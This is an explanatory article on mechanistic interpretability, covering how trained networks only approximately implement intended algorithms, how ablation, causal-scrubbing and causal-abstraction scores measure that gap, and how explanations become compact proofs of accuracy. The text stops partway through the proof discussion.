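# When a Neural Network Only Approximately Implements the Intended Algorithm

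## What does it mean for a network to implement an algorithm only approximately?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, and adds up the results. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are mostly right. No programmer writes down the method the trained network uses, and usually nobody knows it. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover this method from the weights.

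A network's activations are the numbers it computes between input and output. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends. The network applies a nonlinear function between multiplications, because without one a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. At the end, the network gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and outputs the answer with the highest logit.

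Transformers, the networks behind current language models, work on sequences of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or, in toy tasks, numbers. They alternate between attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer moves information between positions in the sequence. Each of its attention heads computes how strongly one position should draw on each of the others, then copies information in those proportions. An MLP layer processes each position separately, applying a ReLU or a similar function between two matrix multiplications. Every layer adds its result to a running total, and the network computes the logits from the final total.

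Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare studying a neural network to turning compiled machine code back into readable source code. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide this reverse engineering into three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. The resulting explanation describes the algorithm that the researcher believes the weights carry out.

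### The idealised model and the error term

An explanation is usually much tidier than the network. Take the description "it attends to the largest number and copies it". Someone could build a network, or at least write down a set of weights, that does exactly this and nothing else. That is the idealised model. The part of the real network's computation that the idealised model leaves out is the error term:

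real network = idealised model + error term

The equation can refer to the logits, a table of attention scores or a single activation. It is true by definition, even for a bad explanation, so an explanation's value depends on what we can say about the error term. Researchers normally start from a trained network and then look for the idealised model. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) instead starts training from weights that implement a known algorithm, under a constraint that keeps the trained network related to them.

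Error terms have several sources, all of which appear in one small experiment. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right on 99.92% of sequences on average. The explanation, as above, is that the head attends most to the largest number and raises the logit of whatever it attends to.

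This explanation is incomplete. It leaves out the order of the four numbers, which has a slight effect on the attention scores. It also leaves out a direct path by which the last number in the sequence affects the logits without going through the head. These effects are real but small. Entries on the direct path have a typical size of about 2.5, while copying puts the logit of the attended number about 22 above the others on average. When Gross and colleagues replaced the order-dependent part of the attention scores with zeros, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. (Replacing part of a computation in order to see what changes is an ablation.)

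The weights also deviate from exact values in the parts that the explanation covers. If attention depended only on the size of the number attended to, the 64-by-64 table of attention scores would have identical rows, and a single pattern would account for the whole table. In the trained networks, the strongest pattern is about 600 times as strong as the next, with singular values (a standard measure of each pattern's strength) of roughly 7,800 and 13. Further study could extend the explanation to cover the order of the numbers, but the second singular value would still be about 13 rather than 0, because it is a property of the weights.

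Finally, the explanation holds only on some inputs. Attending to a number reliably gives that number the highest logit only if the number is above about 6.6. The largest of four random numbers falls below this limit in only between one and two of every 10,000 sequences, so an explanation that is wrong on those sequences loses very little average accuracy.

### Equal answers, different computations

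Comparing answers is not enough to measure the error term, because an idealised model can always agree with the real network and still be the wrong explanation of it. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) construct two small systems with noisy units, one with feedback loops and one a simple forward chain. For every input, both systems have exactly the same output probabilities at the moment the response appears, so no number of trials that record only input and output at that moment can tell them apart. Recording one interior unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

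Ordinary training also produces such differences. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to track whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then searched each network for its circuit, the subset of components that produces a given behaviour. Here, that was the smallest group of units that carries the running answer. To find it, they transplanted activations from one input to another and checked whether the output changed to match. The circuit had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. These counts depend on how often the transplant must work (here more than 90% of the time), but the threshold was the same for every network.

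These networks could still be using one algorithm spread over more or fewer units. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, removed that doubt by choosing the algorithms themselves. They wrote six procedures for checking whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. From these they generated 600 transformers, all at least 96% accurate, so accuracy alone would have put them all in one group. On a 0-to-1 score that compares internal activations, the average was 0.43 among the different sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

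Accuracy doesn't measure faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches the network's internal computation as well as its outputs. More than one explanation may be faithful. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined one tiny network that computes XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true) and found 85 different circuits, each of which computed XOR perfectly on its own. Each circuit could be interpreted, on average, as more than 500 different sets of logic gates, all consistent with its activations. The number of explanations fell when they trained networks on several tasks at once, so spare capacity probably accounts for some of them. Still, a network has no single error term until someone chooses an idealised model to compare it with.

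Some differences in weights don't change what a network computes. If the weights leading into a ReLU neuron grow tenfold and the weights leading out shrink tenfold, every output stays the same. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) shows that a common method of simplifying networks, which keeps the neurons whose activations vary most, can choose different neurons after such a rescaling. On rescaled copies of the same network, its selections overlapped about as much as random ones would.

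### When an error cannot change the answer

Suppose the idealised model is right about an input and the real logits differ from the idealised ones by a limited amount. Whether the real network is also right depends on the margin, which is the correct answer's logit minus the highest wrong answer's logit. If no logit moves by more than ε, the correct logit can fall by at most ε and a wrong one can rise by at most ε, so the margin shrinks by at most 2ε. *FragileFlow* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this step to carry guarantees from one version of a model to another. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) gives the resulting rule that the winning answer cannot change if the margin is greater than twice the largest shift in any logit.

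Suppose the idealised logits are 5 for the correct answer and 3 for the best wrong one, a margin of 2. If no logit is off by more than 0.9, the correct answer still wins, because the worst case is 4.1 against 3.9. If the logits can be off by as much as 1.1, the worst case is 3.9 against 4.1, so the correct answer may still win, but the error bound no longer guarantees it.

The rule is conservative because it allows for the two errors having opposite signs. If both logits were too high by 1.1, they would be 6.1 and 4.1, and the margin would still be 2. So we can often conclude more if we know how the errors are related as well as how large they are.

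Few networks have a large margin on every input, and Asiaee proves a version of the rule for whole populations of inputs. It covers experiments that transplant the same internal values into a network and a simplified copy of it. For any ε, the share of cases where the two disagree is at most the share where the original's margin is 2ε or less, plus the share where some logit is off by more than ε. If the first share were 3% and the second 1%, the two would disagree at most 4% of the time. A larger ε lowers the second share but raises the first. When the margin is close to zero, no realistic limit on the logit error can guarantee agreement.

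### A network with ten parameters

One trained network, M₂,₂, is small enough to show all of this at once. It comes from *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, released as test cases for interpretability. M₂,₂ reads two numbers, x₀ and then x₁, and outputs the position of the second-largest, which is the smaller of the two. It is a recurrent network with two neurons and ten weights. Two weights bring in the current number, four carry the neurons' values from one step to the next, and four turn the final values into two logits.

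ARC first rescales the neurons, which changes no output, so that the two input weights become +1 and −1. Call the neurons u and v. After the first number their values are

u₁ = ReLU(x₀)
v₁ = ReLU(−x₀)

and after the second

u₂ = ReLU(x₁ − p·u₁ + q·v₁)
v₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + r·u₁ − s·v₁)

where p and s are positive and at most 1, while q and r are at least 1. A high u₂ favours position 0 and a high v₂ favours position 1. The difference between the logits is therefore

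Δ = logit₁ − logit₀ = B·v₂ − A·u₂

with A and B both positive. The network is right if Δ is negative whenever x₁ is larger than x₀, and positive whenever x₁ is smaller.

ARC also gives hand-built weights that do this perfectly. Their algorithm is to subtract one number from the other and check the sign. The weights p, q, r and s are all 1, and each logit is one neuron's final value minus the other's. Since v₁ − u₁ is always −x₀, the final values are u₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and v₂ = ReLU(x₀ − x₁), and the logits are x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁. For the inputs 3 and 5, the logits are 2 and −2, so the output is position 0, where the 3 is.

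In the trained network, p, q, r and s take less tidy values. The inputs can be plotted on a plane with x₀ on the horizontal axis and x₁ on the vertical axis, so the correct dividing line is the diagonal x₁ = x₀. u₂ and v₂ reach zero along rays from the origin. These rays and the vertical axis divide the plane into six regions, and Δ is linear within each region.

| Sign of x₀ | Position of x₁ | Neurons above zero | Δ |
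|---|---|---|---|
| positive | above r·x₀ | u | −A(x₁ − p·x₀) |
| positive | between p·x₀ and r·x₀ | u and v | (Ap + Br)x₀ − (A + B)x₁ |
| positive | below p·x₀ | v | B(r·x₀ − x₁) |
| negative | above s·x₀ | u | −A(x₁ − q·x₀) |
| negative | between q·x₀ and s·x₀ | u and v | (Aq + Bs)x₀ − (A + B)x₁ |
| negative | below q·x₀ | v | B(s·x₀ − x₁) |

In the four regions where only one neuron is above zero, the answer is always right. In the first row, for example, x₁ is above r·x₀. Because r is at least 1, x₁ is also above x₀, so Δ should be negative. Because p is at most 1, x₁ is also above p·x₀, so Δ is in fact negative. The same reasoning applies to the other three rows.

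Every mistake therefore lies in the two wedges where both neurons are above zero, which the diagonal runs through. There Δ has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, which would have the correct sign everywhere if a₀ and a₁ were equal. ARC found that the two coefficients agree to within about 1 part in 2,048 (2¹¹) in both wedges.

The error rate follows from the angle between two lines. The network switches its answer where Δ is zero, on the line x₁ = (a₀/a₁)x₀, while the correct answer switches on the diagonal x₁ = x₀. The network is wrong for inputs between these lines. The first line's slope differs from 1 by about 1/2,048. Near a slope of 1, a line's angle in radians changes by half as much as its slope, so the lines are about 1/4,096 of a radian apart. The inputs between them form two wedges, one on each side of the origin, with a combined angle of about 1/2,048 of a radian. ARC draws the two inputs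 independently from a standard normal distribution, so every direction in the plane is equally likely. The share of wrong answers is therefore the wedges' share of a full circle, 1/(2π × 2,048), or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the rate ARC measured.

The margin argument gives the same slivers. Inside a wedge, Δ is the sum of an idealised part, a₁(x₀ − x₁), and an error term, (a₀ − a₁)x₀. The error term can reverse the sign of Δ only if the two inputs differ by less than about 1 part in 2,048. For example, if a₀ is larger than a₁ by that proportion and x₀ = 1, the network gets x₁ = 1.0002 wrong and x₁ = 1.001 right.

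None of this requires the trained weights to resemble the hand-built ones. With A equal to B, the values p = s = 0.5 and q = r = 1.5 also make a₀ and a₁ exactly equal, and such a network never errs. For the inputs 3 and 4, its neurons end at 2.5 and 0.5, while the hand-built network's neurons end at 1 and 0. Comparing the two networks weight by weight would show a large difference, even though they always give the same answer. In M₂,₂, training had to get a balance between weights nearly right.

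### A measurement, a bound and an estimate

There is more than one way to arrive at an error rate like 1 in 13,000, and each supports a different claim about the gap between the network and the intended algorithm. The simplest is to run the network on random inputs and count the mistakes. At this rate, 130,000 input pairs would produce about ten errors, give or take three. The count estimates how often the network fails on typical inputs, but it doesn't show whether the network is right on any particular untested pair.

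A proved bound covers every input. Checking the limits on p, q, r and s, and that a₀ and a₁ never differ by more than 1 part in 2,048, proves that M₂,₂ errs on at most about 1 pair in 13,000. In larger networks, a proof must allow for the unexplained parts combining in the worst possible way, so the accuracy it guarantees is lower than the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues wrote compact proofs, which take far less computation than trying every input, for the transformers that pick the largest of four numbers. One of these proofs guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3%, while the true average is 99.92%.

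The third kind of claim is a mechanistic estimate, deduced from the weights without running sampled inputs or proving anything. ARC offers its own figure for M₂,₂ as one, though that deduction is so complete that it is nearly a proof. Estimates can also be very crude. For a network that chooses among ten answers, 10% is a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy before any analysis. ARC's *Competing with sampling* aims for an algorithm that computes a network's average behaviour from an explanation, which may be as large as the network and unreadable to people. ARC judges such estimates mainly by whether they are as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation. When it released the collection, it had not met this standard for a 432-parameter relative of M₂,₂.

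## How do experiments measure the gap, and what do they miss?

M₂,₂ has only ten weights, so its error rate can be worked out by hand. For larger networks, researchers usually test an explanation by changing something inside the network and comparing what happens with what should happen if the explanation is right. The result is normally a single score, whose meaning depends on what they changed and which inputs they used.

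### Removing everything outside the circuit

The simplest test is to ablate every component outside the proposed circuit and see whether the circuit can still do the task. If M(x) is the network's output on input x, the ablated output is

F(x) = M(x), with every activation a outside the circuit set to a replacement value ã

The replacement may be zero, the activation's average over a set of inputs (mean ablation), or its value on some other input (resample ablation). Zeros destroy all the information a component carries. The other two destroy only what varies from one input to another. For tasks with one right and one wrong answer, a common score is the share of the logit difference that survives:

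recovered = (F_correct − F_wrong) / (M_correct − M_wrong) × 100%

A score of 100% means the circuit separates the right answer from the wrong one as strongly as the whole network does. A score above 100% means it separates them more strongly, and a negative score means it ranks the wrong answer higher.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examines this score on the most studied circuit in any language model. The circuit performs indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with about 124 million parameters. Given "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to", the model should continue with "Anna". The circuit's discoverers had used mean ablation of whole components at particular token positions and reported a score of 87%.

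Other reasonable choices gave very different results. Ablating individual connections between components, rather than whole components, raised the score substantially. Resampling and ablating at every token position tended to lower it. Across combinations of these choices, scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%. The circuit's discoverers specified it as connections at particular positions, and the combination that best matches that specification had a median score well over 100%. The seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues compared had used seven different combinations, so there was no standard to follow.

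The score even depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the network's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the network's gives 100%, even though the circuit matches the network on neither prompt. Dividing on each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Scores also vary widely between prompts in GPT-2 Small, where the middle half can span 50 percentage points and a few outliers reach tens of thousands of percent.

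Part of the disagreement arises because different ablations measure different things. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes the proportion of characters so far that are x's. One of its connections carries only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. Resampling preserves this information, so the circuit can omit the connection, but replacing the values with zeros destroys it, so the circuit has to include the connection. Three automatic circuit-finding methods had seemed to fail on this network, but all three recovered the circuit perfectly once the target was defined with the same kind of ablation that they used. A faithfulness score therefore depends on the ablation as well as the circuit. The choice of ablation doesn't explain the spread between prompts, which remains when the method is fixed.

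### Testing what the components compute

Ablation tests which components matter, but an explanation usually also describes what they do. Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues introduced in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (2022), tests that description too. It uses the fact that an explanation implies some activations are interchangeable. If a component computes only one property of the input, the network should perform just as well when that component's activation is replaced with its activation on another input with the same property.

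Take the transformers that pick the largest of four numbers, and the explanation that the attention head copies the largest. For the input 3, 17, 42, 8, the test would go as follows:

1. The head's output should depend only on the largest number, so replace it with the head's output on another random sequence whose largest number is 42, such as 42, 5, 30, 11.
2. The direct path from the last number to the logits should not matter, so replace its contribution with the one from any random sequence.
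3. Record the loss (the penalty for wrong or unconfident answers) and repeat for many inputs.

For an explanation with several steps, the procedure works backwards from the output and resamples the inputs to each step in the same way. The usual score is

loss recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_network) × 100%

where L_random is the loss when the network's answers are paired with the wrong inputs at random.

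This is a stricter test than deleting the rest of the network, because an explanation can fail by misdescribing a component that matters. But an explanation that treats nothing as interchangeable automatically scores 100%, since there is nothing to resample. The score therefore has to be read alongside how much the explanation leaves out. The full procedure also takes a lot of computation, because it treats every path through the network separately and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

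### Swapping the variables of an algorithm

In causal abstraction, researchers first write down an algorithm, then look for its variables inside the network. For example, a network might receive four items in two pairs and have to output "true" when both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm computes two variables, whether the first pair matches and whether the second pair matches, then compares them.

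An interchange intervention tests whether the network has the first of these variables. On the input A, A, B, C, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is no. On D, E, F, F, the first pair doesn't match. If we run the algorithm on the first input but take the value of "the first pair matches" from the second input, neither pair matches and the answer becomes yes. The researchers make the corresponding swap in the network and check whether its answer also becomes yes.

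A variable may be spread over many neurons. To deal with this, researchers apply an invertible function, called an alignment map, that is supposed to gather each variable into its own block of numbers. They swap one block, reverse the map and let the network finish its computation. An automatic search usually chooses the map that gives the most agreement. The score is interchange intervention accuracy:

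IIA = swaps after which network and algorithm give the same answer / all swaps tried

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats IIA as a measure of how closely an algorithm approximates a network. It is one of several possible measures, which differ in how they handle rare, large errors.

### Maximum or average?

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, gave the formal definition. It was meant for scientific models in general, and their main example is a simple description of El Niño standing in for detailed maps of wind and sea temperature. Let τ translate the network's internal state into values of the algorithm's variables, and let ω translate a change made inside the network into a change to those variables. There are then two ways to predict the result of an intervention i on input x. We can run the network and translate the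 result, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm. When both read the same inputs, the distance between them is

d = max over all x and i of distance[ τ(Network(x, i)), Algorithm(x, ω(i)) ]

The algorithm is an α-approximate abstraction if d is at most α, and the abstraction is exact when α = 0. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even then, agreement under interventions doesn't establish where in the network each variable is represented.

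Beckers and colleagues also give weaker versions for cases where some inputs are more likely than others, and IIA, as researchers use it, is weaker than these.

| Measure | Over inputs | Over interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Original definition | maximum | maximum |
| Expected distance | average | maximum |
| Tail probability | share of inputs with an error of at least β | maximum |
| Intervention distribution | average | maximum over changes to the algorithm, average over the ways to make each change in the network |
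| IIA | average | average |

Suppose the distance is 0 when the answers agree and 1 when they don't, and they disagree on one swap in 10,000. The average distance is 0.0001, close to the best possible value, but the maximum is 1, the worst possible value. The average and maximum also differ greatly for M₂,₂, whose errors vary in size. Its error term near the diagonal is (a₀ − a₁)x₀, which is tiny on average but has no upper limit because x₀ has none.

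Sometimes the average is clearly the better choice. Beckers and colleagues mention setting a room to 70°F. Someone could do this by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, and most predictions about a room at 70°F would then fail. We ignore this possibility because we know how heaters work. With a neural network, the researcher usually has to choose the distribution of interventions without such knowledge, and that choice can determine the result.

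Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, measured how agreement between a network and a simplified copy changes as more neurons are altered. The network recognised handwritten digits, and the copy kept 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer, chosen because their activations varied most. Each test swapped a random selection of these neurons between two images, in both the network and the copy. When each neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, the two gave the same answer 99.0% of the time. At a 50% chance, agreement fell to 68.9%. For a copy simplified by a different method, it fell from 98.4% to 55.9%. It is hard to say which figure better measures a copy's faithfulness. Large random swaps can put a network into states that no real input produces, so the lower figure may understate faithfulness, but the higher one covers only mild changes.

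### A good match that fails on new inputs

Changing the inputs can have a similar effect. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained two-layer transformers to close brackets correctly in sequences with 20 bracket types. They simplified the second attention layer by compressing the vectors that determine its attention scores to as few as four dimensions. On bracket patterns from training, the simplified and original networks agreed almost 100% of the time. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified version often disagreed with it.

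A simplified network can also perform better than the original. When Friedman and colleagues made the layer put all its attention on the single highest-scoring position, the simplified network matched the original on new patterns. On brackets nested more deeply than in training, it did slightly better than the original, which was right about 75% of the time. Someone who studied only the simplified network would therefore have overestimated the original's accuracy on deeper nesting.

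Friedman and colleagues also found gaps in a more realistic setting. They took four-layer transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code and simplified one attention head at a time. For characters in words that had already appeared, simplifying one particular head reduced agreement with the original model to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on programming languages absent from training. The gap was smaller for spaces and keywords, and there was no clear gap for Java with deeper nesting.

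A likely reason is that this kind of compression keeps whatever varies most across the inputs used to fit it. A feature that varies little on those inputs ends up in the error term, and leaving it out has no visible effect until an input depends on it. These were small networks, and fitting the simplification on more varied inputs might close some of the gaps. Still, a score from the training distribution is weak evidence that an explanation holds where nobody has yet checked the network's behaviour, which is where it would be most useful.

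### Tests that too many explanations pass

Even a perfect score may not single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues also tried interchange interventions on the tiny XOR network with 85 perfect circuits. They tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to map them onto the neurons with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

Adding neurons produced more competing explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping. Counting every circuit in a large network isn't possible, but the last few layers of one that told handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits. These explanations are not identifiable in the statistical sense, because the available data cannot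 determine them uniquely.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a more general result. If the alignment map can be any invertible function, then every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it perfectly, provided that:

- the possible inputs can be listed (the list may be infinite);
- different inputs always produce different activations in each layer;
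- every layer has some activations that lead to each possible answer;
- the network has enough neurons in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables.

If a layer's activations determine the input, a flexible enough map can recover the input, run the algorithm itself, and then choose activations that make the rest of the network produce the required answer. The network then appears to implement the algorithm, even though the map is running it.

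The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could find such a map from limited data, but Sutter and colleagues found some. Their non-linear maps reached an IIA of over 80% on the matching-pairs task with untrained networks. On indirect object identification, they reached 100% with untrained language models from the Pythia family, a set of open models built for research. Sutter and colleagues measured these scores on examples they had not used to find the maps. The untrained networks had random weights and could not do the tasks, so there was no algorithm to find.

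Restricting the map to linear functions helps. In a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear maps came close to a perfect score only after the model was trained. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they sometimes don't. It also doesn't remove every false positive. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can combine causally unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject came to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

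*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that such results are a general problem for the field. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because they had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests. The paper's equivalent of the salmon is BERT, a language model from Google, with random weights. A simple classifier could use its activations on 300 film-review sentences to predict better than chance whether a review was positive. Random networks preserve much of the information in their inputs, so finding information in a network is poor evidence that the network learned to use it.

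### Proposed remedies

The most direct remedy is to run the same analysis on networks that cannot contain the proposed mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing the real score with scores from randomised copies of the network. If the real score beats those of all 20 copies, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 21, just under the conventional 5% threshold. Other comparisons randomise only one block of the network, shuffle the correct answers, or use a version saved partway through training. These comparisons take little compute and would have revealed the perfect scores on untrained language models, but they cannot distinguish between two explanations that both do better on the trained network than on the random ones.

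The paper distinguishes two causes of ambiguity. One is that the range of permitted explanations can be too wide, as with unrestricted alignment maps, and the solution is to narrow it. The other is that the network can have several pathways that each produce the behaviour, which calls for trying more kinds of intervention. Dropping interventions never reduces the ambiguity, because every explanation that passes the full set of interventions also passes any smaller set drawn from it.

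*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) suggests also judging explanations by qualities that philosophers of science value, such as simplicity and success on new data. These qualities give researchers a principled reason to prefer one explanation, but Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity alone did not narrow the candidates to one.

Asiaee addresses the uncertainty in the scores. The method requires researchers to state the distribution of inputs and interventions in advance, then gives a confidence interval that stays valid however often they check the results. For the simplified digit network with mild swaps, 64 tests were enough to establish at least 90% agreement. For indirect object identification, average recovery was 96.4% for a circuit of three attention heads and 97.2% for one of thirteen. These scores are precise, but they hardly distinguish a small circuit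 from one four times its size. Any recovery above 100% is also counted as 100%, which hides the overshooting that Miller and colleagues found. Asiaee says the method reliably estimates a chosen score but cannot establish that the explanation behind it is correct.

Another approach tests whether two networks share an explanation without first saying what it is. Sun and Toneva treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their test creates variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, then checks whether a network's internal activations are more similar to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. The score is 1 if the two are equally similar on average and 0 if the network's own variant is always closer. On indirect object identification, the average score between GPT-2 and Pythia models was 0.13,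 while the averages within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92. This fits earlier work that found different circuits in the two families. The test could let researchers study a small model in place of a large one. However, the variants share an explanation only if the altered components were irrelevant, so mistakes in finding the circuit can distort the score.

### What sampling leaves open

All of these tests sample inputs and interventions. A single failed swap refutes the claim that an explanation is exact, and a low average can refute the claim that it is a good approximation. Success is less informative. If 10,000 independent tests produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, but only for the distribution that the tests came from. We still don't know how bad a rare failure could be, or what happens on inputs outside that distribution.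 Deliberately searching for failures makes the test harder to pass, but a search that finds none has the same limitations.

Very small networks can sometimes be tested on every possible input. For example, there are about 16.8 million sequences of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, so a computer can check a network's answer on all of them. But activations can take far more values, so trying every intervention is usually infeasible even in these networks. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) similarly notes that learning an abstraction that holds in every environment would require data from infinitely many environments. A guarantee about untested cases has to come from reasoning about them, for instance by pessimal ablation, which sets the unexplained parts of the network to the values that would hurt performance most.

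## How does an explanation of a network become a proof about it?

Gross and colleagues turn an explanation into a program that reads a network's weights and returns an accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach. They developed the method on their transformers that pick the largest of four numbers, where they could compare each guarantee with the true accuracy.

### The theorem and its two parts

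Every theorem in the study has the same form:

s̄ = average of f(l, M(t)) over D ≥ b

Here M is the network, t is an input, l is its correct answer, D is the distribution of inputs, and f scores the network's answer. Gross and colleagues score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and weight all 64⁴ possible sequences equally. The average score s̄ is then the network's accuracy, and b is its guaranteed minimum.

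The proof consists of a program, C, and a mathematical argument, Q. C takes a set of weights and returns a number. Q shows that, for any network with the same architecture, this number is never higher than the network's true average score. Running C on a trained network M gives b = C(M), so the network's accuracy is at least b. In the interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Gross told Filan that C is a function in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and Q is a pen-and-paper proof.

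C is a verifier program, so its bound holds even if the explanation behind it is false, though a bad explanation can make the bound weak. The explanation guides choices in C's design, such as which inputs to group together and which parts of the network to calculate exactly, but Q doesn't rely on it. If C were run on a network that had learned to pick the smallest number, the result would be close to zero, which is a correct lower bound for that network.

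Gross and colleagues judge a proof by its length and its tightness. Strictly, the whole proof is Q together with a full record of running C. Q is much shorter than the list of weights, so they measure length by the amount of computation in C. They report this amount as a count of arithmetic operations and as a formula for how it grows with network size and input length. Tightness is b/s̄, the share of the true accuracy that the proof recovers.

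This definition of length covers only the work needed to check a proof. As Gross told Filan, it excludes the time researchers spend studying the network and the search for any helpful numbers they write into the proof.

The empty proof has C return 0 without reading the weights, which is valid because accuracy is never below 0%. At the other extreme, brute force has C run the network on every input, so b equals s̄. Gross and colleagues draw a straight line between the two. Running the network on half the inputs, and counting the rest as wrong, guarantees about 50% accuracy for half the work. This takes no understanding of the network, so an explanation helps only if it leads to a proof above the line, with a higher bound for the same work.

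### Setting the unexplained parts to their worst values

A proof has to allow for everything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues do this by pessimal ablation, which replaces the unexplained parts of the network's computation with the most damaging values they could take on any input. If the answer is still right with those values, it is right whatever the real values are.

Suppose that on some group of sequences, the attention head gives the correct answer a margin of 9. The direct path from the last number to the logits changes this margin by anything from −4 to +3, depending on that number. Pessimal ablation uses the worst case, −4, for every sequence, which leaves a margin of 5. This single check proves that the network is right for all 64 possible last numbers. If the head's margin were only 3, the result would be −1, and all these sequences would have to be counted as wrong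 in the proof, although the network may get most of them right.

The loss is greater when a proof takes several worst cases separately. The direct path may be at its worst when the last number is 5, and attention when it is 60. No real sequence ends in both numbers, but a proof that handles the two parts separately has to allow for the combination because it doesn't track which last number each worst case came from. Gross and colleagues call such combinations relaxed inputs. Including them can lower the bound but can't invalidate it, and it lets C cover very many real sequences with a few checks.

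### The explanation as five tables

The networks are tiny, with 8,320 weights each. Gross and colleagues trained each one on 384,000 random sequences, fewer than 2.5% of the possible ones. With one attention head and no MLP layer, the whole calculation reduces to looking up entries in five tables:

logits = direct[last] + Σᵢ αᵢ · (copy[tᵢ] + place[i])

αᵢ = exp(score[last, tᵢ] + order[last, i]) / Σⱼ exp(score[last, tⱼ] + order[last, j])

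Here tᵢ is the number in position i, and αᵢ is the share of attention it receives. The shares add up to 1. "Score" and "order" determine how much attention each number gets because of its size and position, respectively. "Copy" and "place" are the effects on the logits of attending to that number and that position, respectively, and "direct" is the path that bypasses the head.

These formulas are exact. The explanation is a set of claims about what the tables contain:

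- "Score" rises with the number attended to and hardly depends on the last number.
- "Copy" raises the logit of the number attended to more than any other.
- "Order", "place" and "direct" are small enough to ignore.

These claims are approximately true, although copying is unreliable for the smallest numbers. When a number goes up by 1, its score rises by 1.236 on average, which multiplies its attention by about 3.4.

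The factor of 3.4 implies that sequences are difficult when their two largest numbers are close. If the two largest are 42 and 17, 42 gets practically all of the attention. If they are 42 and 41, 42 gets only 3.4 times as much attention as 41, so what the head copies from 41 can matter.

### From 16.8 million sequences to 179,000 cases

Brute force runs the network on every possible sequence, without using the five tables. Gross and colleagues estimate that this takes about 2⁴⁷ operations, or 140 trillion, which Gross told Filan can be done in a minute or so. But each number added to the sequence multiplies the number of possible inputs by 64. For a network that finds the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times as many as it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model.

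According to Gross, the next proof uses only one insight from the explanation, that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single number. The proof treats everything else as an error term.

A useful proof has to consider how much attention each number gets together with what the head copies from it. The head's output is an average of copied values, weighted by attention, and an average is never worse than the worst value in it. C could therefore get a valid bound by assuming that all the attention goes to the worst number in the sequence. But then the largest number would get no attention, and the guaranteed accuracy would be 0%.

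Gross and colleagues do this with what they call pure sequences. A pure sequence contains at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. The sequence 3, 17, 42, 8 isn't pure, but it lies between the pure sequences 3, 3, 42, 8 and 17, 17, 42, 8. If the network passes the test below on both of these, it must also be right on the original.

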